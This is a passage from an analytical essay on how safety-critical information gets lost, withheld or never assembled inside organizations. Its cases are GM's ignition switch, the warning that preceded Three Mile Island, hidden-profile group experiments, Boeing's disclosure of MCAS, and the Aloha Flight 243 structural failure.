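GM's budget rules also discouraged engineers from looking beyond their own vehicle. *GM Ignition Switch Debacle*, an analysis by the safety consultancy Aerossurance, quotes Valukas as saying that anyone who wanted a change that affected other vehicles became responsible for the cost in those vehicles too. Some employees took no notes at safety meetings because they believed GM's lawyers did not want any, so a later investigator often could not find out what a committee had discussed or who had attended.

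### A new switch with the old part number

In April 2006 DeGiorgio approved a stronger switch but kept the old part number, and the new switch went into production that summer. According to Valukas's findings, as recounted in Electronic Design's *Report details engineering's role in GM Cobalt switch defect*, others at GM could have connected the accidents to the old switches more easily if they had known about the redesign.

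In 2007, GM's staff began to recognize that airbags in Cobalts were failing to inflate. The accident data for cars from before the 2008 model year looked very different from the data for later ones. Anyone who knew that the switch had changed would have suspected it immediately. But because the part number was the same, the investigators believed that all the cars had the same switch. An unchanged part could not explain why the failures had stopped, so the difference in the data seemed to count against the switch as the cause. A meeting of everyone involved would have corrected this only if DeGiorgio had been there and told them about the redesign. When an engineer began to suspect a change, DeGiorgio denied that he had made one.

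The change came to light in 2013, through a lawsuit by the family of a young woman who had died in a Cobalt. The family's expert took apart two ignition switches and compared them. Murphy (2014), who chaired the House subcommittee looking into the recall, complained in *Opening Statement of the Honorable Tim Murphy* that GM had not done this in more than seven years of investigation.

### The trooper who put the facts together

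On October 24, 2006, a 2005 Cobalt left a road in St. Croix County, Wisconsin, and hit a telephone box and two trees. The airbags did not inflate, and two teenage passengers died. Edwards, Beech and Plume (2014) reported for Reuters that none of the three girls in the car was wearing a seatbelt.

Keith Young, a state trooper who specialized in accident reconstruction, found the ignition in the "accessory" position. He then found five complaints to federal regulators about Cobalts that had stalled while moving. In three of them, the driver's leg had touched the ignition or the key chain. He also found GM's bulletin to dealers about the switch. He concluded that the ignition had slipped into "accessory" before the crash and disabled the airbags.

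Young knew far less about the car than GM did, but he had a wreck in which the key was in the wrong position and the airbags had not inflated, and he had to explain why. GM's engineers in 2005 were trying to explain the stalls and had no crash to explain. A team from Indiana University investigated the same wreck for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator. The team gave two theories. One was Young's explanation, and the other was that the first impact, with the telephone box, had affected how the airbag system responded.

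GM had a copy of Young's report in its files from 2007, according to MPR News, but the engineers investigating the airbags did not see it until 2014. The Truth About Cars noted in *Why Isn't NHTSA Sharing The Blame With GM?* (2014) that the Indiana report was also on GM's servers and that GM's staff had not seen it either.

NHTSA did little better, although Young had sent it his findings. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Staff Report on the GM Ignition Switch Recall* (2014) concluded that the agency never explored the link between the ignition and the airbags. According to IndustryWeek's *US Auto Regulator Admits Failures in GM Ignition Switch Case*, NHTSA later admitted that its investigators had not shared all their information with each other, and that the link was "contrary to the expectations" they had.

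Evidence about the ignition switch was also scattered across filing categories. Carmakers report claims of death and injury to NHTSA by component, and there was no code for the ignition switch. GM filed the Wisconsin crash under "Unknown". It used "Engine and Engine Cooling" for a case in which a mother and daughter's car stalled and floodwater swept them off the road. Both examples come from the Center for Auto Safety's *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report* (2014).

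### When GM knew, and how many people died

There is no single date on which GM learned of the hazard. Murphy said the company worked out in 2009 that the airbag failures were connected to the car's power mode, which depends on the key's position, and took four more years to link them to the switch. Valukas said that by 2011 GM's staff knew the switch might be to blame. Prosecutors set the date at spring 2012, when some engineers, supervisors and lawyers knew that the switch could disable the airbags. GM later admitted that it had failed to disclose the defect from then until February 2014. The executives who considered a recall in December 2013 received no information about deaths and put off a decision.

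The two facts finally appear together in General Motors' *2005-2007 Cobalt/Pursuit/G5 Front Airbag Non-Deployment* (2014), a slide for the recall. It lists a torque that may be below specification as a cause, and airbags that do not deploy unless the ignition is in "run" as the effect. On February 7, 2014, GM notified the regulator of a defect in 619,122 cars, a figure from NHTSA's *Special Order* (2014). By March the recall covered more than 2 million cars, and it eventually reached 2.6 million.

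The number of deaths attributed to GM's ignition switch depends on the standard of proof. GM first counted 13 and had acknowledged 15 by September 2015. A compensation fund financed by GM received 4,343 claims and accepted those for 124 deaths and 275 injuries (Los Angeles Times, *GM ignition switch fund pays out $594.5 million*, 2015). But the fund made no technical evaluations, and 61% of the claims it accepted potentially involved another factor, such as drunk driving or an unfastened seatbelt, according to Autoblog (2015). The fund accepted only that the switch may have played a part in the 124 deaths, and how many the switch actually caused is unknown.

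### Were the engineers missing a fact?

The Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, called Valukas's report a whitewash. The group argued that GM did not need to know about the airbags to recognize a safety defect, because a car that stalls in traffic is dangerous anyway. GM had lost a court case on this point in 1976, and stalling had led to more than 300 safety recalls. If the group is right, GM's engineers knew of a hazard in 2005 and discounted it.

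Both accounts can be true because the switch created two hazards. GM knew about the stalls and discounted the danger. Valukas himself said the engineers were wrong to think the stalls were not a safety issue. The disabled airbags were an unassembled hazard, which GM knew about only in pieces held by different people. Discounting the stalls helps explain why GM missed the airbag problem, because an engineer who had treated the stalls as dangerous would have had a reason to ask what happens in a crash.

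The group also has some reason to suspect the source. GM commissioned the report, and the 2015 settlement agreement between prosecutors and GM, attached to the Justice Department's *Verified Complaint* (2015), is addressed to Valukas and two colleagues at his law firm. GM looks better if its engineers failed to connect two facts than if they ignored a danger they understood. Still, the unread trooper's report and the unchanged part number are hard to explain if everyone already knew about the airbags.

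The airbag hazard was "unassembled" at first. Young knew about it from 2007, so from then on it belongs under "not passed on". From 2012 it belongs under "withheld", based on GM's own admissions.

### The warning before Three Mile Island

More than a year before the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, the company that supplied the reactor, had pieced together the whole hazard, but his warning did not reach the plant's operators.

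It concerned an incident at another of the company's reactors, Davis-Besse in Ohio, on September 24, 1977. Derivan, the shift supervisor that day, describes how it began in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*. The steam generators lost their water supply and stopped carrying heat away, so the reactor's coolant grew hotter and expanded. The rising pressure opened a relief valve on the pressurizer, a tank that regulates coolant pressure. The valve should have closed when the pressure fell, but it stuck open, and coolant kept escaping. Because the leak was at the top of the tank, its water level rose even though the reactor was losing water. The operators turned off the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at only 9% of full power, and they closed a second valve in time to prevent damage.

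Thirteen months before the Three Mile Island accident, a senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox wrote in a memo that operators had mistakenly cut back emergency cooling in an earlier incident, and warned that the same mistake could cause a very serious accident under other circumstances. The engineer urged the company to give operators clear instructions, but the President's Commission on the accident found that no new instructions resulted. On March 28, 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the plant, the operators cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the reactor's core melted.

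The commission wrote that the warning "fell between the cracks". The engineer, Bert Dunn, worked in the department that analyzed emergency cooling, but another department dealt with customers. Its staff worried that his proposed instructions could make operators fill the reactor's cooling system completely with water, which they had been trained to avoid. The staff referred the question to a third department, which had not settled it when the accident happened. Dunn's department could probably have answered the objection quickly. No one had rejected the warning, and each person could reasonably think that somebody else was dealing with it.

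Other warnings besides Dunn's memo were lost. Relief valves had stuck open nine times at Babcock & Wilcox plants before the accident, and the company had not told its customers. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licensed the plants, also lost track of safety problems. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that if a problem affected several plants, the NRC could label it "generic" and license an individual plant without resolving it. Charles Perrow made this accident his model for the "normal accident", in which small failures interact unexpectedly, but at least one person had expected this interaction.

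### Groups in the laboratory

Investigators of such cases know in hindsight which two facts mattered, but in an experiment, psychologists can decide in advance who knows what and measure how often groups find the answer. Garold Stasser and William Titus did this in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985), asking groups of four students to choose the best of three imaginary candidates for student body president. In some groups every member read all the information about the candidates, while in others each member read only part of it, though the group together had all of it.

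Psychologists call the second arrangement a *hidden profile*, because the best choice is visible only to someone who has all the pieces. Here is one way to build it for two candidates and four people:

| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| What each member reads | 2 good points, 4 bad | 4 good points, 1 bad |
| What the group has in total | 8 good points, 4 bad | 4 good points, 4 bad |

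All four members read the same bad points about A, but each reads a different pair of its good points. They all read the same good points about B, but each reads a different one of its bad points. Every member therefore arrives preferring B, although A is better on the full information.

In Stasser and Titus's experiment, 83% of groups chose the best candidate when every member had all the information. Only 24% did when the researchers split the information so that most members first favored the same weaker candidate. About a quarter of the members in these groups had preferred the best candidate before the discussion, so talking barely helped.

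Part of the explanation is arithmetic. Suppose each member has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact he or she knows. A fact that all four know comes up with probability

1 − (1 − 0.3)^4 ≈ 76%,

but a fact that only one member knows comes up with probability 30%. If the answer depends on two facts, each known to a different person, the chance that both come up is only 9%. And mentioning a fact does not guarantee that anyone will use it, because people tend to defend the choice they came in with.

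In 2012 Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod combined 65 studies of this kind, covering 3,189 groups, in *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making*. Groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the best option than groups whose members all had full information. They mentioned two standard deviations more of the facts members had in common than of the facts only one member had. Groups that brought up more of the latter tended to make better decisions. *Quality of group decisions by board members*, a later experiment, cites the meta-analysis for the finding that groups often fail to share specialist information, and attributes this to their tendency to stay with whatever most members preferred beforehand.

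These results make GM's failure in 2005 less surprising. If groups miss the answer even when they have every relevant fact and have been asked to decide, a committee that thinks it is discussing key rings should miss it more often. The comparison is loose, though. Lumen Learning's *Group Decision Making* cautions that laboratory groups usually receive more information than real ones, so the results may not always carry over. Students who have just met also can't phone colleagues the next day or reconsider over months, as members of a company committee can.

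### What organizations changed afterwards

GM dismissed 15 employees and disciplined five others. It also put one person in charge of vehicle safety, added 35 investigators and started a Speak Up for Safety program, as DBusiness reported in *GM Receives ‘Brutally Tough’ and ‘Deeply Troubling’ Report*. Valukas made 90 recommendations, including that employees certify every year that they had reported all their safety concerns. These measures help when someone recognizes a danger but hesitates to report it. They would have done little in 2005, because an engineer who thought the stalls were only a nuisance could have honestly signed the certificate.

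In its 2015 settlement with prosecutors, GM paid $900 million and accepted an independent monitor, a condition that fits the problem better. The monitor's duties included reviewing how well engineering analyses from lawsuits reached the people who decide on recalls, according to the Justice Department's *United States v. General Motors Company*. The evidence of the changed switch had emerged in a lawsuit.

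Most of the public evidence that GM improved comes from people who benefit if it did. In 2015 the head of NHTSA called his agency's oversight of GM effective and extended it for a year, but he was judging his own program. By mid-June 2014, GM had announced 39 recalls since January, including one for other models whose keys could also slip out of "run". The recalls could mean that GM's departments had started sharing information, or that the company was clearing its backlog while under investigation. Mark Reuss, a GM executive, acknowledged that Valukas had not examined whether other parts had changed without a new part number, as WardsAuto reported in *GM Pledges to Fix Safety ‘Failures,’ But Questions Remain*.

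In response to Three Mile Island, the nuclear industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, partly to circulate incident reports among plants. With such a system, the staff at Three Mile Island could have learned about the incident at Davis-Besse. The institute's effect on safety is hard to measure because core damage is so rare that a few decades without it could be luck, and because the industry changed its training and procedures at the same time.

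Experiments offer cleaner tests of smaller remedies. *How to achieve synergy in group decision making* (Schulz-Hardt and Mojzisch, 2012) argues that a group has to discuss and think about its information intensively and without bias. One way to counter bias is to have a devil's advocate argue against the favored option. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that talked freely, but they also had more personal conflict, which could make a decision harder to carry out. The paper adds that the benefit may shrink when the hidden profile is stronger, as it was at GM, where nearly all the engineers' information suggested that the stalls were a matter of convenience. A devil's advocate in 2005 might have argued that stalls were dangerous, but would still have needed to ask someone who knew about the airbags.

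## What happens when someone decides not to tell the testers?

In November 2016, two Boeing pilots learned that software on its new airliner, the 737 MAX, could push the nose down at low speed. The federal officials who decided how much training airline pilots would need believed the software activated only during a rare high-speed maneuver, and nobody at Boeing corrected them. Within two and a half years, two of the aircraft had crashed, killing 346 people.

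Boeing later admitted that the two pilots had deliberately concealed what they knew. If so, they made a *disclosure decision*, a choice about whether to share a fact about a system's design with the people who test, certify or operate it. GM's engineers made no such decision about the airbags in 2005, because they had not yet seen the danger.

### What MCAS did

Boeing began developing the 737 MAX in 2011 and gave it larger engines than the previous model, the 737 NG. The engines changed the plane's aerodynamics, which made its nose tend to pitch up in a high-speed wind-up turn, a sharp corkscrew that test pilots fly but airline pilots should never need. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, could have refused to approve a plane that did this.

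Boeing's remedy was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. At first, MCAS could do this only in such turns, at about 60% to 80% of the speed of sound. Boeing agreed to this description in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2021), which postponed a criminal trial of the company.

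During test flights, Boeing found that the plane also handled unacceptably as it approached a stall, the point at which the wings lose lift. It extended MCAS to deal with this, which allowed the software to operate at speeds as low as 20% of the speed of sound, including in the minutes after takeoff. Christopher Hart led the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, which published its findings in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). He described the change as one from "a relatively benign system to a much more aggressive system".

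MCAS relied on one sensor at a time to measure the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor wrongly showed that the nose was too high, MCAS pushed the nose down, and could do so again after the pilots had corrected it. The FAA (2021) later listed both the single sensor and the repeated commands as safety issues.

Boeing's engineers had considered what would happen if MCAS failed. They classified one such failure as "hazardous", so its probability could be no higher than 1 in 10 million. To meet that limit, they counted a 1 in 1,000 chance that the plane would be in the relevant part of its flight range, which left the system itself a much easier target:

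10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review objected that the 1 in 1,000 figure was meant for choosing test flights, not for calculations like this one. Without that figure, the system would have had to be a thousand times more reliable.

Boeing also assumed that a pilot would respond to a false MCAS activation within four seconds. MCAS moved the stabilizer 0.27 degrees a second, or about 1.1 degrees in that time, which Boeing thought a pilot could easily overcome. The four-second figure came from FAA guidance, but the panel found no studies to support that guidance, and a NASA study had found that airline pilots took substantially longer.

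The rules for modified aircraft made it easy to miss how the sensor and MCAS would interact. Boeing had to examine each change and whatever the change affected. The sensor was unchanged from the 737 NG and MCAS did not affect it, so the review did not cover it, even though a bad reading from the sensor could activate MCAS.

### How MCAS disappeared from the manuals

When the FAA reviews a new airliner, one group of officials decides whether it is airworthy, and another, the Aircraft Evaluation Group, decides how much extra training pilots of the previous model need. At Boeing, technical pilots dealt with the Aircraft Evaluation Group, while other employees dealt with the airworthiness officials.

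In June 2015, Boeing's chief technical pilot and some colleagues told the training group that MCAS worked only in high-speed turns, which was true at the time. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, Boeing removed MCAS from the draft crew manual in early 2016, around the time of a revision to the software, and had no formal process to ensure that all the relevant specialists agreed. In August 2016 the training group provisionally chose "Level B" training, which pilots could complete on a tablet in a few hours. Boeing wanted to avoid "Level D" training, which generally required a full flight simulator.

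On November 15, 2016, the chief technical pilot was flying a simulator when MCAS came on at low speed. He wrote to a fellow technical pilot that it was "running rampant" and that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". His colleague answered that it wasn't a lie, because "no one told us that was the case". A senior engineer confirmed that MCAS could operate outside high-speed turns.

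Soon afterwards, an official from the training group asked the chief technical pilot about the simulator flight, and the pilot did not mention the wider range. A week after the flight, Boeing returned a draft of the group's report with the pilot's proposal to delete a reference to MCAS because it was "outside normal operating envelope". He repeated the request in January 2017. The group agreed, and neither its July 2017 report nor the US airlines' manuals mentioned MCAS.

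| Who | What they knew before the first crash | When they learned that MCAS worked at low speed |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing's engineers | The full speed range and the reliance on one sensor | When they extended it |
| Boeing's technical pilots | At first only the high-speed version, later the wider range | November 15, 2016 |
| FAA airworthiness officials | Some knew of the wider range, but Boeing's documents did not make the sensor inputs clear | After the extension, on a date Boeing's admission leaves out |
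| FAA training group | Only the high-speed version | After the crash of October 2018 |
| Airlines | Nothing from their manuals or training materials | After the crash of October 2018 |

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on October 29, 2018, killing 189 people. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on March 10, 2019, killing 157. In both accidents, a faulty sensor reading led MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly.

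### Withheld, or not passed on?

Much of this information was not passed on, though apparently no one was hiding it. Boeing's engineers extended the range of MCAS without telling the company's own technical pilots, who found out by chance in a simulator. The technical pilots had apparently not yet learned of the wider range when Boeing removed MCAS from the draft manual, so the omission did not begin as an attempt to conceal it.

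Similarly, some airworthiness officials at the FAA heard that MCAS had been extended to low speeds, but the agency's training group did not. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had not updated its certification plans to describe the low-speed function. Discussions of MCAS were "so fragmented" and held in such "disconnected groups" that officials had difficulty seeing how it affected the plane. The FAA had also handed the review of MCAS safety documents back to Boeing employees authorized to act on the FAA's behalf. Boeing's unit for this work had about 1,500 people, and the FAA office that oversaw it had 45, including 24 engineers.

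PBS's *Regulators fault both Boeing, FAA in certifying 737 MAX* (2019) reported that the panel had found that Boeing "withheld key information". The panel's own wording is milder and describes poor communication more than concealment. But its members could not see what Boeing had told FAA officials in some briefings, and the technical pilots' chat became public only a week after the panel finished.

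In the 2021 agreement, Boeing admitted that after that chat its two technical pilots "intentionally withheld and concealed" the wider range from the training group. Prosecutors accepted that the misconduct was not widespread and that senior management had not facilitated it. They also took into account that other Boeing employees had told the airworthiness officials about the wider range.

In *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure criticized "a lack of transparency on the part of Boeing's management" and the FAA's oversight. According to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*, the staff concluded that Boeing had "withheld crucial information from the FAA, its customers, and 737 MAX pilots", and Republicans on the committee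 called the report partisan.

The staff found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation of MCAS and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing therefore had evidence against its assumption that pilots would respond within four seconds, four years before it extended the system.

The technical pilots may not have known about the hazard at all. By Boeing's account, they concealed the speeds at which MCAS could operate, but nothing in the agreement indicates that they knew one bad sensor could bring down the plane. The engineers who classified a failure as hazardous were closer to knowing this, but they trusted pilots to cope. On the six-step scale, the engineers discounted the hazard, while the technical pilots withheld a fact that could have led someone else to find it.

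### Would telling have prevented the crashes?

Paul Cassell, a lawyer for victims' families, argues in *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) that honest disclosure would have led to pilot training that prevented both crashes. The Ethiopian crash makes this less certain. On November 7, 2018, nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions to the flight manual for handling a stabilizer that moves on its own. Four months later, the Ethiopian crew still could not save their plane.

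A new page in a manual is weaker than simulator practice, so their failure doesn't refute Cassell. But the Joint Authorities Technical Review describes a case in which written instructions did little. After a 2005 accident, the FAA required crews of another 737 model to put on oxygen masks when an altitude warning sounded. An FAA inspector was later aboard one of these planes when the warning sounded, and the crew did not put on their masks.

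The panel thought that more FAA involvement in certifying MCAS would probably have made the design safer. Officials who fully understood the system would likely have demanded a special analysis of its unusual use of the stabilizer. That analysis would likely have shown that the stabilizer could overpower the elevator, the surface pilots use to raise the nose. Telling the training group could have prepared crews for a hazard that the airworthiness engineers, if fully informed, could have removed.

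### An acquittal, and a case with no conviction

The 2021 agreement does not name the technical pilots. Creamer Media's *Boeing settles 737 Max fraud charge with $2.5bn agreement*, citing an unnamed source, identified one as Mark Forkner, the chief technical pilot. Prosecutors charged him that October and argued at trial that he had deceived the FAA to defraud Boeing's airline customers. His lawyers responded that Boeing's engineers had kept him uninformed and that he was a scapegoat. They had earlier said that his chat messages were about a simulator that wasn't working properly. A Texas jury acquitted him in March 2022.

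Prosecutors failed to prove that Forkner committed fraud, which requires intent, so the verdict does not show that the training group had the information. His charge also differed from Boeing's, which was conspiracy to defraud the United States, so the verdict does not strictly contradict the company's admission.

Forkner's acquittal by the only jury to consider his part weakens the account of deliberate deception. Boeing had accepted that the agreed facts proved the charge against it "beyond a reasonable doubt", but the pilots had not signed the agreement, and the company had reason to prefer an account that blamed two employees to one that blamed its management. It is well established that the training group did not get the information, but the claim that someone withheld it rests on the chat, the later emails and Boeing's admission.

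No jury has heard the case against Boeing itself. In January 2024, two days before the 2021 agreement was due to expire, a door plug came off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. In May the U.S. Department of Justice determined that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to run an adequate program to prevent and detect fraud. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal.

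In May 2025, prosecutors proposed to drop the charge in return for about $1.1 billion in fines, payments to families and spending on safety and compliance. They argued that a jury might acquit Boeing and leave it with no further punishment (Yamat, *Families of plane crash victims ask US appeals court*). O'Connor dismissed the case that November. He said he had no authority to refuse, although the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability to ensure the safety of the flying public" (Newsmax, *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case*, 2026). On March 31, 2026, a federal appeals court unanimously declined to revive the case (WTOP News, *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash*, 2026).

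### Why people and firms keep quiet

Boeing had a financial reason to keep the training group from reconsidering. If their 737 NG pilots could learn the MAX on a tablet, airlines would save a lot of money and have more reason to choose it over a rival's aircraft. Boeing estimated the cost of simulator training at $243.6 million. In 2014, one technical pilot wrote to the other that "nothing can jepordize" Level B.

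Prosecutors based the criminal fine in the 2021 agreement on that estimate, so it was also $243.6 million. A fine equal to the gain is a weak deterrent on its own. If a firm thinks it has a 50% chance of being caught, it expects to save $243.6 million by keeping quiet and to pay $121.8 million in fines. Boeing's other costs were far larger, including $1.77 billion in compensation to airlines and $500 million to the victims' families under the same agreement. But Boeing owed them only because planes had crashed, so an employee who expects no crash will leave them out of the calculation.

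Fear of delay can also discourage disclosure. Telling testers about a late design change invites questions, and the answers may require new tests. The House staff, drawing on whistleblowers, wrote that everyone who worked on the MAX could see the schedule pressure. In November 2016, five days before the simulator flight, the chief technical pilot warned colleagues about a possible change to another flight control. He wrote that going back to the regulators with a new difference would be "a huge threat" to the training decision.

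Liability discourages people from writing things down, as it did at GM's safety meetings. It also makes late disclosure harder than early disclosure, because anyone who speaks up after an accident reveals how long they stayed silent. Boeing admitted that the second technical pilot told the training group after the Lion Air crash that he had not previously known about the wider range.

People are reluctant to carry bad news even when they have nothing to lose. Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser called this the *mum effect* in *On Reluctance to Communicate Undesirable Information* (1970). In their experiment, students had to tell another participant about an important telephone call from home, which some understood to be about good news and others about bad news. Those with bad news were more likely to mention the call without saying which kind of news it was.

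The students had not caused the bad news, and nobody was going to punish them for delivering it. A technical pilot who has to correct his own briefing is in a worse position. In 2014 the chief technical pilot wrote that if Boeing lost Level B, the blame would be "thrown squarely on my shoulders". The experiment can't show how much such fears influence employees in a large company, who have months to reconsider and a professional duty to speak. But the students' partial messages resemble his emails to the FAA, which repeated the old description of MCAS and left out the change.

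### Is withholding only structural secrecy under another name?

Someone persuaded by Vaughan's account of Challenger could object that organizational structure fully explains what happened. Boeing and the FAA had each separated training from airworthiness. The engineers had no routine for alerting the technical pilots to the extension, and the pilots worked for a company that treated Level B as a design goal. On this view, saying that two people "decided" not to tell blames individuals for something the organization made likely.

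The objection holds for the months before November 15, 2016, when the technical pilots did not yet have the information to disclose. It is weaker after that date, because the information had reached the people responsible for passing it on. An official from the training group asked one of the pilots about the flight on which he had discovered it, and the group sent the pilots a draft report to correct.

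One can tell withholding from structural secrecy by asking whether the information would have arrived if the person who held it had wanted it to. Bert Dunn wanted operators to get his warning before the Three Mile Island accident, but it never reached them. At Boeing, one sentence in an email would have been enough to pass the information on. The distinction is less clear at Chernobyl, where official secrecy was part of the structure. Operators there never received an explanation of a dangerous control-rod effect seen at another plant in 1983.

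Structure also determines how many people have to stay silent before a fact is lost. Suppose each person who could tell the training group has a 30% chance of keeping quiet. With one such person, the fact is lost 30% of the time. With three who decide independently, it is lost about 3% of the time (0.3³). Colleagues who share an employer and a sales target do not decide independently, so adding more of them helps less than this calculation suggests. A direct route from the FAA's airworthiness officials to its training group would have helped more, because those officials had nothing to lose if pilots needed simulator training.

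After the crashes, Boeing made its technical pilots report through the chief engineer instead of the business side of the company. This may reduce the pressure on them, but they still decide what to tell the FAA. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended giving the training group every system difference between a new aircraft and its predecessor, whether or not engineers think it matters for safety. The group would then have to find the important differences in a long list. But the rule would work equally well whether a pilot hid a change or forgot to mention it, so the FAA could adopt it without settling which happened at Boeing.

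## Are there accidents whose hazard no one knew about?

Thiokol's engineers knew what cold did to rubber, Boeing's engineers knew that MCAS relied on one sensor, and a state trooper worked out why a Cobalt's airbags had not inflated. John Downer argues that in some accidents, which he calls epistemic, no one knew about the hazard. Engineers can design a system carefully, test it thoroughly and still be wrong, because the same false belief shaped both the design and the tests.

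In *Anatomy of a Disaster*, Downer (2010) counts an accident as epistemic only if the people who relied on the false assumption had reasonable and logical grounds for it beforehand. Someone elsewhere may have known the assumption was false, so an epistemic accident is not always one whose hazard nobody knew about.

### Why a careful test can miss a hazard

A test has to match real use in everything that affects the result, and testers must judge what that includes. Downer (2017), in *The Aviation Paradox*, gives the example of testing whether a jet engine can survive hitting a flock of birds. Testers fire dead birds from a cannon into the engine while it runs at full power. They use freshly killed birds because thawed ones have lost moisture. Engineers still disagree about how many birds to fire, what kind to use and how fast to fire them.

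An unlimited number of factors might matter, and testers can control only some of them, which they choose based on what they already believe about the system. Philosophers call this the problem of relevance. If engineers wrongly believe that a factor is harmless, they ignore it in the design and leave it out of the test that could have corrected them. When the system passes, they become more confident in the false belief.

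*On Ignorance and Apocalypse* (Downer, 2019) gives the example of a bacterium that a German company modified in the 1990s to turn farm waste into alcohol. By Downer's account, the US Environmental Protection Agency's initial tests used sterile soil. When researchers in Oregon added the bacterium to soil with living microorganisms, the wheat growing in it died within two weeks. How close the bacterium came to causing a disaster is disputed, and the lead researcher withdrew her claim that the agency had formally approved field trials. Although the case is good evidence that a test can omit something important, it does little to show that such hazards are unavoidable, since another laboratory found this one by using ordinary soil.

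Downer also argues from logic that epistemic accidents must exist, because some accidents result from false beliefs about how a system works, and even the best-founded beliefs about a system are uncertain. This doesn't quite follow, since every accident so far could have come from a belief that someone held carelessly. The argument does show that care alone can never rule out an epistemic accident. We have to look at actual cases to learn whether one has happened, and Downer accepts that many accidents, perhaps most, have organizational causes instead.

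### Aloha Airlines Flight 243

Downer's main example is a Boeing 737 that lost an 18-foot section of its upper fuselage at 24,000 feet while flying between Hawaiian islands on April 28, 1988. A flight attendant, Clarabelle Lansing, was swept out and died. The pilots landed the plane, and the other 94 people aboard survived.

The aircraft's skin was made of aluminum panels that overlapped at their edges, where glue and three rows of rivets held them together. Boeing's designers meant the glue to carry the load from cabin pressure. On early 737s the glue often bonded badly. Moisture got in and caused corrosion, and the load shifted to the rivets. Cracks then started at the rivet holes.

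Boeing's engineers thought they had two protections against such cracks. They expected cracks to grow slowly enough for inspectors to find them. If the skin tore anyway, metal strips called tear straps would turn the crack aside, so that a flap of skin would open and let the air out safely. The design allowed for a tear of up to 40 inches. But both protections failed on Flight 243 because small cracks at neighboring rivets suddenly joined into one long crack, a pattern called multiple site damage.

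The engineers had good evidence for their beliefs. They had dropped blades through pressurized fuselage sections, and the skin had flapped as intended. They had also pressurized half a fuselage 150,000 times, twice the number of flights in its design life, without producing major cracks. The Aloha aircraft failed after 89,680 flights. Unlike the test fuselage, which had sound glue and sat in a dry laboratory, the aircraft had bad glue and had spent 19 years in salt air.

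Boeing even had evidence about multiple site damage. Maclin, a Boeing engineer, reports in *Performance of Fuselage Pressure Structure*, an account of the tests, that cracks at neighboring rivets had developed naturally in an earlier model, the 707. The cracks linked up, and the skin still flapped safely. *Demonstrating damage tolerance of composite airframes* also supports Downer. It states that the 737's design did not originally take this kind of damage into account.

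The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air accidents, saw the case differently. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the failure of Aloha's maintenance program to detect the damage. The FAA's *Boeing 737-200*, a later review of the accident, lists nearly two decades of warnings about the joints:

| Year | Warning |
|---|---|
| 1970 | Airlines report corrosion in the joints, and Boeing tells them how to seal the gaps |
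| 1972 | Boeing stops using the glued joint in new aircraft and tells airlines to inspect old ones for corrosion |
| 1974 | Boeing adds an inspection for fatigue cracks, and reports begin of tear straps coming unglued |
| 1987 | After cracks appear at four joints, Boeing issues an alert covering twelve, and the FAA makes inspection of two compulsory |

The fuselage most probably failed first at a joint that Boeing's alert covered but the FAA's order did not. An FAA employee testified that the agency chose the two joints covered by the order because statistics showed they were more likely to crack, and because it recognized how much work the inspections required.

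Aloha had warnings of its own. In a letter to the airline, the NTSB (1989) noted that Aloha had already found a 7.5-inch crack along the same joint on another of its 737s. Fatigue depends mainly on the number of flights, and Aloha's aircraft made about three for every hour in the air, twice as many as Boeing had assumed. Aloha scheduled a major structural inspection every 15,000 flying hours, and Boeing recommended one every 20,000, but Aloha's interval allowed 45,000 flights, compared with 30,000 in Boeing's plan.

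Five months before the accident, Aloha's inspectors missed cracks at a different joint on the same aircraft, though their equipment should have detected them. The inspector who found the cracks that Aloha did repair had received two hours of formal training in this kind of inspection. A passenger boarding Flight 243 noticed a crack in the fuselage but did not tell the crew.

Aloha's president disputed that the cracks were detectable. The Los Angeles Times' *Probers Blame Aloha Airline in Fatal Accident* (1989) reported that he called the problem industry-wide. It also reported that one of the five board members dissented because he thought the whole airline system shared responsibility. Downer gives the finding about maintenance less weight because, he says, US accident reports conventionally assign blame.

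As with GM's ignition switch, there were two hazards. Boeing, the FAA and Aloha all knew that the joints were deteriorating. The second hazard was that the tear straps might not stop a tear, and it is hard to find anyone who knew that before the accident. In 1985 the NTSB had asked for tests of whether flapping would work elsewhere, in the pressure bulkhead (the wall at the rear of the cabin) of other Boeing aircraft. Maclin writes that Boeing became unsure during the 1980s how severe multiple site damage might get, but he gives no more exact date. In later tests, panels with many small cracks at the joint burst instead of flapping.

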